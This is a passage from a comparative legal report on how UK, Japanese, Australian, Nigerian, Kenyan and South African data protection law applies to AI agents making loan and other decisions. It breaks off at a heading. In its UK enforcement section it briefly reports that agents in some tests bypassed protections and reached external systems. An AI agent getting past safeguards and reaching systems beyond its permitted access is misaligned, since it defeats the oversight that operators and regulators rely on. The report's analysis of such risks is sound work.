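| Agent supplier | Default tools, memory settings and logs | Processor if it follows the lender's instructions; otherwise a controller, perhaps jointly with the lender |
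| Model developer | Whether to keep the lender's prompts for training | Processor when it runs the model for the lender; controller for its own training |

The agent supplier is the hardest to classify. A processor may choose some technical details without becoming a controller. But if the supplier builds the agent to search every applicant's social media, and the lender cannot turn this off but accepts it because it improves the results, both companies have arguably decided how to use the applicants' data.

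Calling the supplier a processor in the contract doesn't settle whether it is one. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026), a report on advertising, tells organisations to get evidence of suppliers' data sources, purposes, responsibilities and controls instead of relying on labels or contractual assurances alone. For the lender, that would mean checking which searches the agent runs and what the supplier keeps.

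The study's warning about broad purposes also applies here. The ICO recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of processing, because an organisation can work out what data it needs only once it has defined the purpose. "Checking whether this applicant can repay £5,000" would justify reading salary payments, while "improving our lending services" could justify reading almost any data. The broader purpose would also make it hard to tell when a supplier had started using the data for its own ends.

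The study suggests that as the number of agents grows, organisations may need supervisor agents to monitor them. A supervisor agent might catch more errors than the clerk does, but it would not count as human involvement under Article 22A.

### The dispute over the reform

The main argument for the reform is efficiency. Ministers considered the old rule too narrow and thought it left companies unsure when they could automate decisions. PPC Land's *UK modernizes data protection with new automated decision framework* reports that the Act lets organisations operate more efficiently while keeping existing protections. The government forecast in 2024 that the bill would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years, but that figure also covered digital identity and data-sharing schemes, so it is a poor guide to the value of automated decisions. The ICO says automation can make decisions faster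 and more consistent, and can help small companies expand.

Critics told Parliament that the bill removed people's right not to have a computer make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data was involved. They also said it missed an opportunity to improve the safeguards, and objected to the minister's power to redefine key terms. Under Article 22D, a minister could in principle declare that approving a batch of refusals counts as meaningful involvement, if both Houses of Parliament agreed.

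The spread of agents strengthens the critics' case. The ICO expects agents to automate increasingly complex tasks and so make more automated decisions. Under the new rules, the person affected has to notice each bad decision and challenge it. Suppose 2% of the lender's refusals are mistakes, so that it wrongly refuses 80 people a month. If half of them challenge the refusal, the other 40 go without a loan they should have received. A careful review of every refusal would probably catch most of those cases.

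But the nine-second clerk would have caught hardly any of them, and the ICO's findings on recruitment suggest that many organisations had that sort of review under the old rule. The reform is better than a sham review but worse than a real one, so its effect depends heavily on whether companies offer safeguards that people use. A refusal email with a working link to a member of staff would help the applicant much more than a paragraph in a privacy policy.

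### Draft guidance and a code to come

The ICO (2026) consulted on its draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. In mid-November it still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so the five criteria may change. They are unlikely to become much weaker, because the ICO says its guidance had long required human involvement to be more than a rubber stamp and that Parliament has now written that requirement into the statute.

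Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In *Automated decision making* (2026), Burges Salmon expected the code by the end of the year. A statutory code carries more weight than guidance because the ICO takes it into account in enforcement. The ICO (2026) has promised separate guidance on agents in the 2026/27 financial year.

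To prepare for this, the ICO ran a call for evidence on agents from 8 October to 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the 37-page document sets out how the regulator currently interprets the law but is not binding. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence. Two that remain open for the lender are how logs can support lawful decisions made in several stages, and what developers should tell their customers so that everyone knows who is a controller.

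### Powers and enforcement

The ICO can demand information, audit a company, order it to stop using data and impose fines. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026) notes that the 2025 Act expanded these powers. For example, the ICO can now require a company to commission an expert report, which would help if a lender could not explain its own agent. Since 19 June 2026, companies have also had a statutory duty to handle data protection complaints, so a refused applicant can complain first to the lender and then to the ICO.

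Breaches of Articles 22B and 22C carry a maximum fine of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A lender with a turnover of £100 million could be fined up to £17.5 million, because 4% of its turnover is only £4 million. The largest fine so far appears to be the £20 million imposed on British Airways in 2020 for poor security.

The ICO has recently relied more on negotiation with AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and five other developers have made or promised changes after two years of scrutiny. These include clearer information about how they use people's data and better ways for people to exercise their rights. The ICO paused similar work with an eleventh company, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into xAI's Grok chatbot. That investigation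 was still under way in October.

The ICO has also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents bypassed protections and reached external systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

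## Japan and Australia: passing data to tools and disclosing automated decisions

Japan and Australia each regulate one part of an agent's work closely and most of the rest through general principles. Japan's law is strictest when personal data passes from one company to another, which can happen whenever an agent calls a tool. From 10 December 2026, Australia requires companies to describe in their privacy policies the important decisions that software makes or helps make.

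Neither country gives people a general right to refuse an automated decision or have a person review it. Someone refused a loan can ask to see their data and have errors corrected, but can't use data protection law to make the lender decide again.

### Japan's rules on purpose

Japan's 2003 Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) has no list of legal bases for collecting ordinary data. According to IAPP's *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, the questions that usually matter are what purpose the company has stated, whether it shares the data and whether the data goes abroad. The Act also covers foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan in connection with offering goods or services there.

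A company must specify its purpose for using personal data as precisely as it can, and either notify people of it or publish it. Under the regulator's guidelines, a company that analyses people's data must describe the purpose well enough for them to foresee the analysis. "To provide financial services" would be too vague for the lender. "To decide on your loan application, including by calculating a fraud risk from your bank and court records" would probably be specific enough.

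Without consent, the company may change its purpose only to a reasonably related one. The lender could try to avoid needing consent at step 7 by listing insurance offers as a purpose from the start. But under separate guidelines for the financial sector, lenders should get consent to their purposes and should not make a loan conditional on accepting direct mail about other financial products.

The APPI generally requires consent to acquire sensitive data, such as medical history, beliefs and criminal records. The guidelines exclude data that merely suggests such a fact, like the purchase of a religious book, so a payment to a clinic probably isn't sensitive data. It is less clear whether a company "acquires" sensitive data when its agent infers an illness from such payments.

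### When is a tool provider a third party?

Article 27 requires consent before a company gives personal data to a third party, with some exceptions. PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) stresses that legitimate interest is not one of them. A lender that could rely on legitimate interest for fraud scoring in Europe therefore needs another legal basis in Japan.

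The most useful exception to the consent rule is entrustment. If a company gives data to a supplier to do work for the company's own purposes, the supplier doesn't count as a third party. The company doesn't need consent, but it must supervise the supplier. Japan's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC, 2026), explains that supervision means choosing a suitable supplier, signing a contract and keeping track of how the supplier handles the data.

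A provider may also fall outside both categories because it doesn't "handle" the data. The law firm Miyake (2026) calls this the cloud exception in *令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*. It applies if the contract and the way the service works keep the provider from handling the personal data its customers store.

| What the provider does with the data | Its role | What the lender needs within Japan |
|---|---|---|
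| Uses it for its own purposes, such as training a general model | Third party | Consent or a specific exception |
| Only carries out the lender's task | Supplier | A contract and supervision |
| Stores it without handling it | Neither | Its own security measures |
| Supplies software that runs on the lender's own computers | Receives no data | Its own security measures |

Whether a tool's provider counts as a supplier or a third party depends more on the terms of service than on the type of tool. Suppose the agent uses a translation tool to read a payslip. If the free version lets the provider train its models on whatever customers enter, the provider is a third party, but it can be a supplier under a paid version that forbids this. An agent told to keep costs down might pick the free version and so disclose the payslip unlawfully.

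### Does a hosted model handle the prompt?

The company that runs the agent's model is harder to classify. In June 2023 the PPC warned businesses that they might break the law by entering personal data in a prompt without consent if the provider used it for anything other than producing the answer. It told them to check that the provider would not train models on the data. The warning suggests that a provider that only returns an answer is acceptable, but it is unclear whether such a provider counts as a supplier or as not handling the data at all.

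*生成AIと個人情報保護法* (松尾, 2024) considers the cloud exception and other options, including consent, entrustment, running a model locally and "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't keep prompts. Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI)* also treats the status of AI providers as uncertain.

The argument against applying the cloud exception to a model provider seems stronger than the argument for it. A model has to analyse what the prompt says about the applicant in order to respond, and the provider may also scan prompts for misuse. The provider could argue that none of its staff see the prompts, and that its servers process text as passively as a hosted spreadsheet sorts numbers. Encrypted storage for agent memory fits the exception much better.

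Lenders would therefore be safer treating the model's provider as a supplier. This adds little burden if the provider is in Japan. If the provider is abroad, the rules on foreign transfers also apply, so a lender using an American model has a strong reason to want the cloud exception to apply.

### Step 4 under Japanese law

Article 28 generally requires consent before the agent sends its summary to the fraud-scoring company abroad. This applies even if the company is only a supplier, because the entrustment rule doesn't by itself cover foreign recipients. The two main exceptions are for companies in the EU or the UK, where the PPC has recognised the protection as equivalent to Japan's, and for companies elsewhere that commit to equivalent standards, usually by contract.

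| Where the company is | It only works for the lender | It also uses the data for its own purposes |
|---|---|---|
| EU or UK | No consent; contract and supervision | Consent |
| Elsewhere, with equivalent standards | No consent; contract, supervision and regular checks | Consent |
| Elsewhere, without them | Consent to the foreign transfer | Consent to the foreign transfer |

Fraud scoring fits badly in the middle column because a scoring company is useful for comparing the applicant with people it already knows about, often from other lenders. Under the PPC's published Q&A, a supplier may not match a client's data, person by person, with data the supplier collected independently. Miyake likewise puts pooling several clients' data outside a supplier's role. A tool that only looks for inconsistencies within the application could be a supplier, but one that checks the applicant against its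 own list of fraudsters is probably a third party.

The lender should therefore ask for consent on the application form. If the company is outside the EU and the UK and lacks equivalent standards, the lender must first tell the applicant which country the data will go to, how that country protects personal data and what the company does to protect it. One consent can cover both the sharing and the foreign transfer, whereas in China the lender may need three.

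As in China, the lender would do better to approve a short list of tools in advance, after checking each tool's terms and the foreign law. A short list would also make the supervision duty manageable.

### What the 2026 amendment relaxes

Japan's parliament passed a major amendment to the APPI on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated it on 17 July. Some changes to criminal penalties take effect on 17 January 2027. The main provisions will take effect by 16 July 2028, on a date the government has yet to set. The PPC was still working on the detailed rules in October.

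The best-known change lets companies share personal data without consent to produce statistics or develop AI. It also lets them collect sensitive data that is already public. The results must describe general patterns, not individuals. According to Miyake, analyzing 100,000 people's purchases qualifies, but assessing one person's creditworthiness does not.

Under this exception, ten lenders could give old loan records to a developer building a fraud model. The lenders and the developer would have to publish what they were doing and agree in writing to use the data only to build the model. The developer could not use the records for anything else or rely on the exception to pass them on. The exception would not cover a lender's agent sending a new application to the finished model for scoring.

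The exception was controversial because it covers sensitive data. Adnkronos' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) names four parties that voted against the bill. A proposal to exclude sensitive data failed. The government accepted that hospitals might share medical records with names attached, because removing names from free text can be difficult. It added that sharing names would be unlawful if the developer obviously didn't need them and the hospital could easily remove them.

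Two smaller changes may matter more to agents in daily use:

- **Sharing that people clearly would not object to.** A hotel booking site may pass a guest's details to the hotel, for example. In the assistant task, this would probably let the agent's supplier give the owner's name to the restaurant. The friend's diagnosis is less certain, because a remark in an old message doesn't clearly show that the friend would want a restaurant to have it.
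- **Protecting life, health or property.** The current exception applies only if consent is hard to obtain. The amendment also allows for good reasons not to ask. The lender might argue that a fraudster should not be able to veto a fraud check, but it can already make the check a condition of considering the application.

### New duties for suppliers and limited fines

The amendment also prohibits suppliers from using a client's data for anything beyond the work the client gave them. At present, the law enforces that limit mainly through the client's duty to supervise its suppliers. According to Miyake, using the data to train a general model or improve the supplier's own product breaches the new rule.

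Suppliers that only follow instructions, such as data-entry firms, will be exempt from most other duties if the contract specifies the whole method of handling the data. The supplier of a tool that is itself an agent would be unlikely to qualify, because the tool chooses part of the method, and a supplier that uses prompts to improve its model would be even less likely to.

The PPC will be able to impose administrative fines for the first time. PwC Legal Japan lists five conditions:

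1. The company committed one of four kinds of violation, such as sharing data without consent.
2. It received money or something else of value for doing so, or for stopping.
3. It failed to take reasonable care.
4. The harm to people's rights is significant.
5. The violation affected more than 1,000 people.

The fine equals what the offending company received, with increases for repeat offenders and reductions for companies that report themselves. If the lender sold 10,000 profiles to an insurer for ¥500 each without consent, the fine would be about ¥5 million. At step 4, however, the lender pays the scoring company, so the lender may have received nothing that the PPC could take away. If the scoring company gave the lender a discount in return for keeping the summaries, the discount might count as something received.

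The fines are therefore better suited to penalizing data brokers than careless users of agents. They don't apply to security failures, which carry the highest penalties in India. The government called the scheme a "small start" and, three years after it begins, will review it and consider whether rules on profiling are needed.

Until the amendment's main provisions take effect, the PPC can only advise, recommend and order. A company that violates the Act's general duties faces criminal penalties only if it continues after an order, and the maximum corporate fine has been ¥100 million. Katsuya Uga, a scholar of information law, says in BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026) that the PPC has rarely issued orders, and issued only one emergency order in 20 years. The amendment makes orders easier to issue and lets the PPC ask cloud companies to help stop a violation, which could be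 useful when an agent's operator doesn't respond.

The PPC does not appear to have published guidance on agents specifically.

### Australia's limits on collection and reuse

Australia's Privacy Act 1988 contains 13 Australian Privacy Principles, which don't list legal bases either. A company may collect personal data that it reasonably needs for its activities, but generally needs consent for sensitive data. It must also collect data directly from the person concerned unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. The web search at step 3 seems to meet that test if the agent is looking for debts the applicant may have concealed, but not if it is reading old social media posts.

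A company may use data for a secondary purpose if the person consents, or if they would reasonably expect the use and it is related to the original purpose. For sensitive data, the use must be directly related to that purpose. Other exceptions include those for legal requirements and suspected serious misconduct.

A separate rule on marketing applies to the insurance offer at step 7. The lender may use details the applicant supplied if the applicant would reasonably expect this and can easily opt out. For details the agent got from a bank or a court register, the lender generally needs consent unless it is impracticable to obtain. It needs consent for any sensitive data.

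Many companies are exempt from these rules. leymish/labs' *Privacy Act, 10 December 2026* (2026) explains that the exemption covers most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less, but not health providers, businesses that trade in personal data or contractors to the federal government. A lender handling 10,000 applications a month would almost certainly exceed the threshold. A start-up that supplies a phone assistant might not, in which case its agent could read the friend's message without the principles applying.

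### Which decisions must a policy disclose?

The new duty comes from amendments that Parliament passed in 2024. It applies if three conditions hold:

1. A company has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal data about that person.

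The privacy policy must then describe the kinds of data the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone and the kinds it contributes to. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* notes that the requirement covers decisions made after the start date even if the company collected the data earlier.

The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), consulted on the disclosure duty in its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) and announced new resources about it on 30 September. The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) wanted the OAIC to limit "computer program" to software that thinks, acts or learns autonomously. The OAIC's guidance, *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, instead applies the term to everything from fixed rules to generative AI. It mentions chatbots but not agents, though agents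 plainly fall within this broad definition.

A program's contribution is substantial if it is a key factor in the human decision, and direct if it is directly connected with that decision. The OAIC considers how much people rely on the output, how often they override it and whether they can see the reasons for it. One of its examples is a loan officer who nearly always follows a program's risk score.

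Human review therefore doesn't remove an Australian lender's duty to disclose the agent's role. The duty applies whether the clerk spends nine seconds or ten minutes on each case, as long as the agent's recommendation is a key factor in the decision. In the UK, by contrast, a proper review by the clerk at step 6 could take refusals outside the rules on automated decisions.

Approvals count too, because the effect on a person can be good or bad. The OAIC lists access to essential credit, housing, jobs and health care among the interests a decision can affect. It also gives the example of a ride-hailing company suspending an account, which may be trivial for most customers but serious for someone who needs the service to reach medical appointments. Advertising can qualify if it leads to personalised prices for significant services, so the insurance offer might qualify too.

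A company is covered even when it uses someone else's software, if it arranged for that use. An employer is covered even if it merely permits staff to use a chatbot to draft assessments that determine promotions. Companies that let staff connect their own agents to work systems would need to find out what those agents do.

### What the lender's policy would say

For step 6, the policy might read:

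> We use an AI agent to decide loan applications based on your application details, bank transactions, public records about you and a fraud score from another company. The agent approves loans by itself and recommends refusals, which a member of staff reviews.

The last word would mislead applicants if the clerk still approved 200 refusals in half an hour. "Approves in batches" would be more accurate. The lender might have to list refusals among the decisions that the agent makes alone, but the guidance has no criteria like the ICO's for deciding when a decision belongs on that list.

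The policy can describe groups of tools and doesn't have to reveal trade secrets such as the exact cut-off score. It should state whether the agent uses more sensitive information, such as health data. As with India's consent notices, the surest way to keep the policy accurate is to restrict the agent to the sources listed in the policy.

### Why disclosure is not a right to contest

A privacy policy describes decisions in general, so a particular applicant can't learn from it that the agent recommended refusal, which court judgment the agent used or what the fraud score was. The new duty also doesn't require the lender to hear an objection. The OAIC wants companies to present the information so that people can challenge the decision, but a challenge must be based on another rule.

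According to Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026), the OAIC aims to help people use rights in other laws and codes, such as anti-discrimination law, administrative law and the insurance industry's code of practice. Administrative law is useful against a government agency that refuses a benefit, but generally not against a private lender.

If the agent confused the applicant with a debtor of the same name, the applicant could learn from the policy that the lender uses public records, ask for the data, find the judgment and have the error corrected. The applicant could also complain to the lender and then to the financial ombudsman. As in India, access and correction would not help against an unfair refusal based on accurate data. The applicant would need evidence of unlawful discrimination, which the policy's general description is unlikely to provide.

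The Australian government agreed in 2023 that people should also be able to request meaningful information about how a company makes automated decisions, but the 2024 amendments did not include that right. It would have entitled the applicant to an explanation, but still not to a second decision.

One advantage of disclosure is that the regulator can check it easily, by reading a policy rather than waiting for a complaint or reconstructing an agent's run. However, a well-written policy could still hide a poor decision process. *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026) reports that the OAIC checked the policies of about 60 organisations in 2026 and found that a significant proportion did not comply. Those checks came before the new disclosure duty.

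### Australian penalties

A policy that omits required content can lead to an infringement notice and a penalty of up to A$66,000, even if nobody is harmed. On 3 December 2026, the OAIC (2026) announced that it had issued its first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers.

The maximum penalty an Australian court can impose on a company for a serious interference with privacy is A$50 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is greater. If the court can't determine the benefit, it uses 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach period in place of the benefit figure. The 2024 amendments added a middle tier of penalties for less serious cases, initially up to A$3.3 million for companies. Since June 2025, people have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy that are intentional or reckless.

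In October 2025, the Federal Court imposed the first civil penalty under the Act, ordering the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million. Hackers had attacked its Medlab business in February 2022 and taken data on more than 223,000 people. The court imposed A$4.2 million for inadequate security, A$800,000 for failing to assess the breach properly and A$800,000 for reporting it late. The regulator has also sued Medibank and Optus over breaches that each affected more than nine million people.

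The court treated the security failure as a separate contravention for each person affected, whereas Brazil's regulator counted TikTok's infractions by type of failure. The maximum penalty at the time was A$2.22 million per contravention, or about A$495 billion in total in theory. The actual penalty was A$26 per person. At that rate, a serious failure affecting one month's 10,000 loan applicants would cost the lender A$260,000, although courts do not calculate penalties that way.

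Australian Clinical Labs had also relied too heavily on an outside cybersecurity firm to assess the attack. A lender would be in a similar position if it accepted an agent supplier's assurances without checking them and the agent then leaked applicants' bank feeds.

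## Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa: rights over automated decisions and the capacity to enforce them

Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, unlike Japan and Australia, give people rights over decisions that software makes alone. If a lender's agent refuses a loan, the applicant can ask for human intervention in Nigeria, request a new decision in Kenya and argue against the refusal in South Africa. The lender may be able to avoid all three rights by having a clerk approve the refusals, because none of the statutes specifies how much the clerk must do.

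In 2025 Nigeria's regulator penalised Meta and a Kenyan court ordered the iris-scanning project Worldcoin to delete its data, so critics who call data protection laws in Africa unenforced overstate the problem. But the regulators had help from courts, campaign groups and, in Nigeria, a competition authority, and none of the cases concerned AI agents.

### Three versions of the right

Section 37 of the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* closely follows the GDPR's Article 22. It has much the same exceptions (contracts, written law and consent) and requires similar safeguards.

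Section 35 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) has the same three exceptions but adds a procedure. A controller that leaves a significant decision to software must tell the person so in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. The person can then ask it to reconsider, or to make a new decision that isn't solely automated. The controller must comply within a reasonable time and report the outcome in writing.

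South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (POPIA) is narrower. Section 71 applies only if the automated processing is intended to profile the person, and the official text, reproduced by ICT Policy Africa, mentions creditworthiness. A loan decision clearly qualifies, and *Artificial Intelligence has POPIA implications*, by the law firm Webber Wentzel, uses one as its example. An agent that blocks an account because a document has expired might fall outside the section. But POPIA also protects companies, so a small business that an agent turned down could rely on it.

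| | Nigeria | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Contract, written law, consent | Contract, law, consent | Contract, law or code of conduct |
| Written notice after each automated decision | Not required | Required | Not required |
| What the person can ask for | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and to contest the decision | Reconsideration, or a new decision that isn't solely automated | A chance to make representations, with enough information about the logic to do so |

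Under POPIA's contract exception, a lender needs no safeguards if its software grants what the applicant asked for. If the software refuses, the lender must hear the applicant's representations, but the section doesn't require a person to consider them. A second agent could presumably consider them instead, as it perhaps could in Brazil.

A Kenyan lender might try the same thing, because section 35 doesn't specify who must "reconsider". But the applicant can instead ask for a new decision that isn't based solely on automated processing, and Kenya's *Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022) require controllers to ensure that people can get human intervention.

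Kenya's written notice gives loan applicants an advantage, because they should learn soon after the decision that an agent refused the loan. In Nigeria, the lender must disclose automated decision-making in its privacy policy, but an applicant who hasn't read the policy may never find out that an agent made the decision.

### Does the clerk's approval count?

The lender will argue that its refusals aren't solely automated, because its clerk spends nine seconds on each. This argument is stronger in these countries than in the UK. The Kenyan regulations define an automated decision as one made "without any human involvement", and nine seconds of review is some involvement. The legal publisher Juta reads South Africa's section 71 the same way in *Vetting and Screening Data Subjects Under POPIA*. Nigeria's section 37 doesn't define "solely".

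Kenya's regulator has since adopted a stricter test. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) defines automated decision-making as deciding without any "meaningful" human involvement. In one of its examples, a qualified person must examine a claim from scratch after an insurer's software declines it, so the clerk would fail this test.

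The definition in the regulations applies only to the regulation that contains it, so it doesn't settle what "solely" means in the Act. A Kenyan court could therefore adopt the regulator's reading for section 35, even if the lender argues that guidance can't override a regulation. In South Africa and Nigeria, an applicant would have to persuade a court or the regulator that a formality doesn't count.

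### Purposes, sensitive data and tools

All three laws include consent, contract and legitimate interests among their legal bases, so the lender can justify reading the application and checking for fraud much as it would in Europe. All three require new uses of data to be compatible with the original purpose. The insurance offer at step 7 would probably fail this test, as it would under the GDPR. Kenya also requires express consent for commercial use of personal data, unless a written law authorises the use and the lender told people about it when it collected the data.

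Kenya's unusually wide definition of sensitive data includes marital status, so the agent's inference that an applicant is getting divorced is probably sensitive. The lender may send sensitive data abroad only with the applicant's consent and confirmation of appropriate safeguards. Health data includes anything that associates a person with specific health services, which seems to cover a payment to a kidney clinic. Only health care providers and people under a legal duty of secrecy may handle health data, so most lenders should keep it away from their agents.

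Two Kenyan rules are particularly relevant to tool calls. A controller that collects data indirectly, as the agent does when it searches the web, must tell the person within 14 days. A processor also needs the controller's authorisation before it engages another company, as in China, whereas a processor in Nigeria only has to notify the controller.

Nigeria's household exemption is narrower than usual because it doesn't apply if the use of personal data violates someone's fundamental right to privacy. In the assistant task, the phone's owner could lose the exemption when the agent passes the friend's diagnosis to a restaurant. The friend might then have a claim against the owner as well as the agent's supplier.

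### What the regulators have said about AI

The Kenyan guidance is the most detailed of the three regulators' statements. It doesn't mention agents, but its definition of AI covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and several parts fit the lender closely:

- An applicant's score and the agent's inferences are personal data, so the applicant can ask to see them.
- AI credit scoring is high-risk. The lender must assess its impact beforehand, offer human review, explain the main factors on request and regularly audit the results for bias.
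- A digital lender that collects contact lists and social media activity it doesn't need to assess creditworthiness breaches data minimisation.
- Before retraining a model or changing its AI supplier, the lender must reassess the privacy risks.
- Companies using generative AI should reduce the risk that it reveals personal data from prompts, retrieved material or "system memory".

The rule on changing suppliers suits software that a company updates a few times a year. If a Kenyan lender's agent picked a different AI tool for each loan application, it could trigger a reassessment several times an hour, so the lender would need to approve a fixed set of tools.

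The guidance also seems to go further than the statute. It tells companies to ensure meaningful human involvement in significant decisions, while section 35 allows decisions without such involvement if a contract requires them or the person consents. The Act's text would support a lender that relied on the contract exception, but the lender could expect the regulator to object.

No single statute mainly governs AI tools in Nigeria, as Templars explained in *Legal Boundaries of AI Driven Recruitment in Nigeria* (2025). In March 2025, the regulator, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, published a directive on implementing the Act. It took effect on 19 September and replaced the country's 2019 regulation, according to Anigbogu's *From principles to practice*. Mondaq's *Use of emerging technologies in data processing* describes the directive as additional guidance for companies, and counts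 tools that decide "with little human involvement" as an emerging technology. That description would fit the lender's agent even with the clerk in place, but section 37 might not cover it. Neither the Nigerian nor the South African regulator appears to have issued guidance specifically on agents.

### Independence, money and penalties

| | Nigeria | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The president, on a minister's recommendation | The president, from three candidates, with the National Assembly's approval | The president, on the National Assembly's recommendation |
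| Maximum administrative penalty | ₦10 million or 2% of annual gross revenue, whichever is greater (₦2 million or 2% for smaller controllers) | KSh5 million or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower | R10 million |
| Largest penalty so far, apparently | $32.8 million, against Meta; later settled | KSh5 million | R5 million |

The Nigerian Act declares the Commission independent, but the government can influence it through its governing council, which includes officials from two ministries, the central bank and a law enforcement agency. The president can remove council members on the minister's recommendation if removal is in the public interest. The Commission keeps the penalties it collects, which helps pay for investigations but gives it a financial interest in their outcome.

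Kenya's commissioner has more protection. A public service body shortlists the candidates, and the commissioner serves a single six-year term and can be removed only on specific grounds, such as incompetence or gross misconduct. The office still depends on the National Assembly for much of its funding.

Kenya's penalty rule applies the lower of two limits, so a lender with a turnover of KSh100 million faces a maximum of KSh1 million per penalty notice, and even the largest technology company faces only KSh5 million, or about $39,000. The regulator issues a notice for each breach that a company fails to correct, and can add up to KSh10,000 a day. Nigeria's 2% rule isn't limited to revenue earned in the country. If it covers worldwide revenue, Meta's maximum in 2025 was about $3.3 billion.

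Kenya's regulator has published useful totals. It had received 9,061 complaints by January 2026, allAfrica (2026) reports, and had eight regional offices. The outcomes were:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Formal decisions | 357 |
| Settlements through mediation and similar methods | 84 |
| Orders to pay compensation | 184 |
| Enforcement notices | 134 |
| Penalty notices | 20 |

Decisions and settlements together come to about 5% of complaints, which suggests that someone who complains about an agent has a small chance of getting a formal decision. This isn't a success rate, because the rest presumably include complaints that the office rejected, that people abandoned or that were still pending.

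Compensation orders outnumber penalty notices by nine to one, and the KSh5 million ceiling on fines doesn't apply to compensation. The regulator ordered Liquid Telecom to pay a man KSh700,000 because it was still using his data a year after he had asked for its deletion, according to allAfrica. If the lender's agent wrongly refused 80 people in a month and each received that amount, the lender would owe KSh56 million, more than 11 times the maximum fine. Awards vary, and few of those people would complain, but compensation is still the larger risk.

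### Nigeria's penalty against Meta

In February 2025, Nigeria's data protection regulator fined Meta $32.8 million, mainly for using people's data for targeted advertising without their express consent. The investigation followed a petition from a Nigerian campaign group. Meta asked the Federal High Court to review the decision, arguing that it hadn't received a fair hearing. The two sides reached a settlement in October, but it is unclear how much Meta paid.

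The competition and consumer protection authority had already imposed a much larger penalty, fining Meta $220 million in July 2024 over WhatsApp's privacy policy and related practices after a long investigation with the data protection regulator. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025.

Nigeria could enforce its rules against Meta because the company has tens of millions of users there and wants to keep them. Meta also had lawyers in court, so the regulator didn't need to enforce an order in California. A small foreign company that supplies AI agents to a few Nigerian lenders has much less to lose by ignoring the regulator.

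### Kenya's ruling on iris scans

Worldcoin offered people cryptocurrency for scans of their irises. In 2022, Kenya's regulator told the companies behind it to restrict their data processing, but they carried on. In August 2023, the regulator obtained a temporary court order against the collection of new biometric data, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023).

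The main ruling came from a separate case brought by the Katiba Institute and four other civil society and legal organisations. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the High Court found on 5 May 2025 that the companies had failed to register or carry out a proper impact assessment. It also found that people hadn't validly consented, partly because of the cryptocurrency and partly because the staff operating the scanners often accepted the terms for them. The finding about staff could matter for agents, because a personal agent that clicks "I agree" before its owner has seen the terms does something similar, although the owner chose the agent.

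The court banned the companies from collecting more data without a proper assessment, or with consent obtained in exchange for cryptocurrency. It also gave them seven days to delete the existing data under the regulator's supervision. The regulator has since confirmed the deletion, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' biometric data after court ruling*. For a company that wants to build a database, this order is probably worse than a fine of KSh5 million.

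Two procedural rulings made the result possible. The court held that the organisations could sue directly because they weren't data subjects and so couldn't use the regulator's complaints procedure. Late in the case, the foreign companies argued that they hadn't been properly served with court papers abroad. The court rejected this because they had agents in Kenya and a Nairobi law firm that had taken part in the case without objecting. A company with no staff or lawyers in Kenya could make the same argument more convincingly.

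### South Africa's fine against a government department

South Africa's Information Regulator fined the Department of Basic Education R5 million in December 2024. The department had planned to publish school-leaving exam results in newspapers, identified by exam number, and hadn't complied with the regulator's order to stop. In December 2025, the High Court in Pretoria upheld the department's appeal and set aside both the order and the fine.

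The regulator had also fined the Department of Justice R5 million in 2023 for failing to comply with an order after a ransomware attack. These cases show that it is willing to penalise the state, which regulators in India and China have only limited power to do. They do not indicate whether it could collect a fine from a foreign technology company.

### How much enforcement is there?

Regulators in Kenya and Nigeria have taken steps to enforce these laws. Kenya's regulator has penalised local businesses as well, including the digital lender Mulla Pride, fined KSh2.975 million in 2023 over threatening messages to people whose details the lender had obtained from others. In August 2025, Nigeria's regulator gave 1,368 organisations, 795 of them financial institutions, 21 days to show that they complied with the Act.

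The three main cases concerned advertising, biometric data and exam results, so they provide no evidence that anyone enforces the rules on automated decisions. This criticism is narrower but harder to answer. People can see an unlawful scanner in a shopping centre and read WhatsApp's privacy policy, but someone whom an agent confuses with a debtor sees only a refusal, and has to suspect a mistake before complaining.

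Relying on other bodies also has advantages. A competition authority can impose larger penalties, and a court can order deletion even when a company has defied the regulator. Civil society groups can bring one case for many people, which would suit an error that an agent repeats across thousands of applications. But these groups choose a few important cases and are unlikely to spend two years on one refused loan.

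### A refused applicant complains

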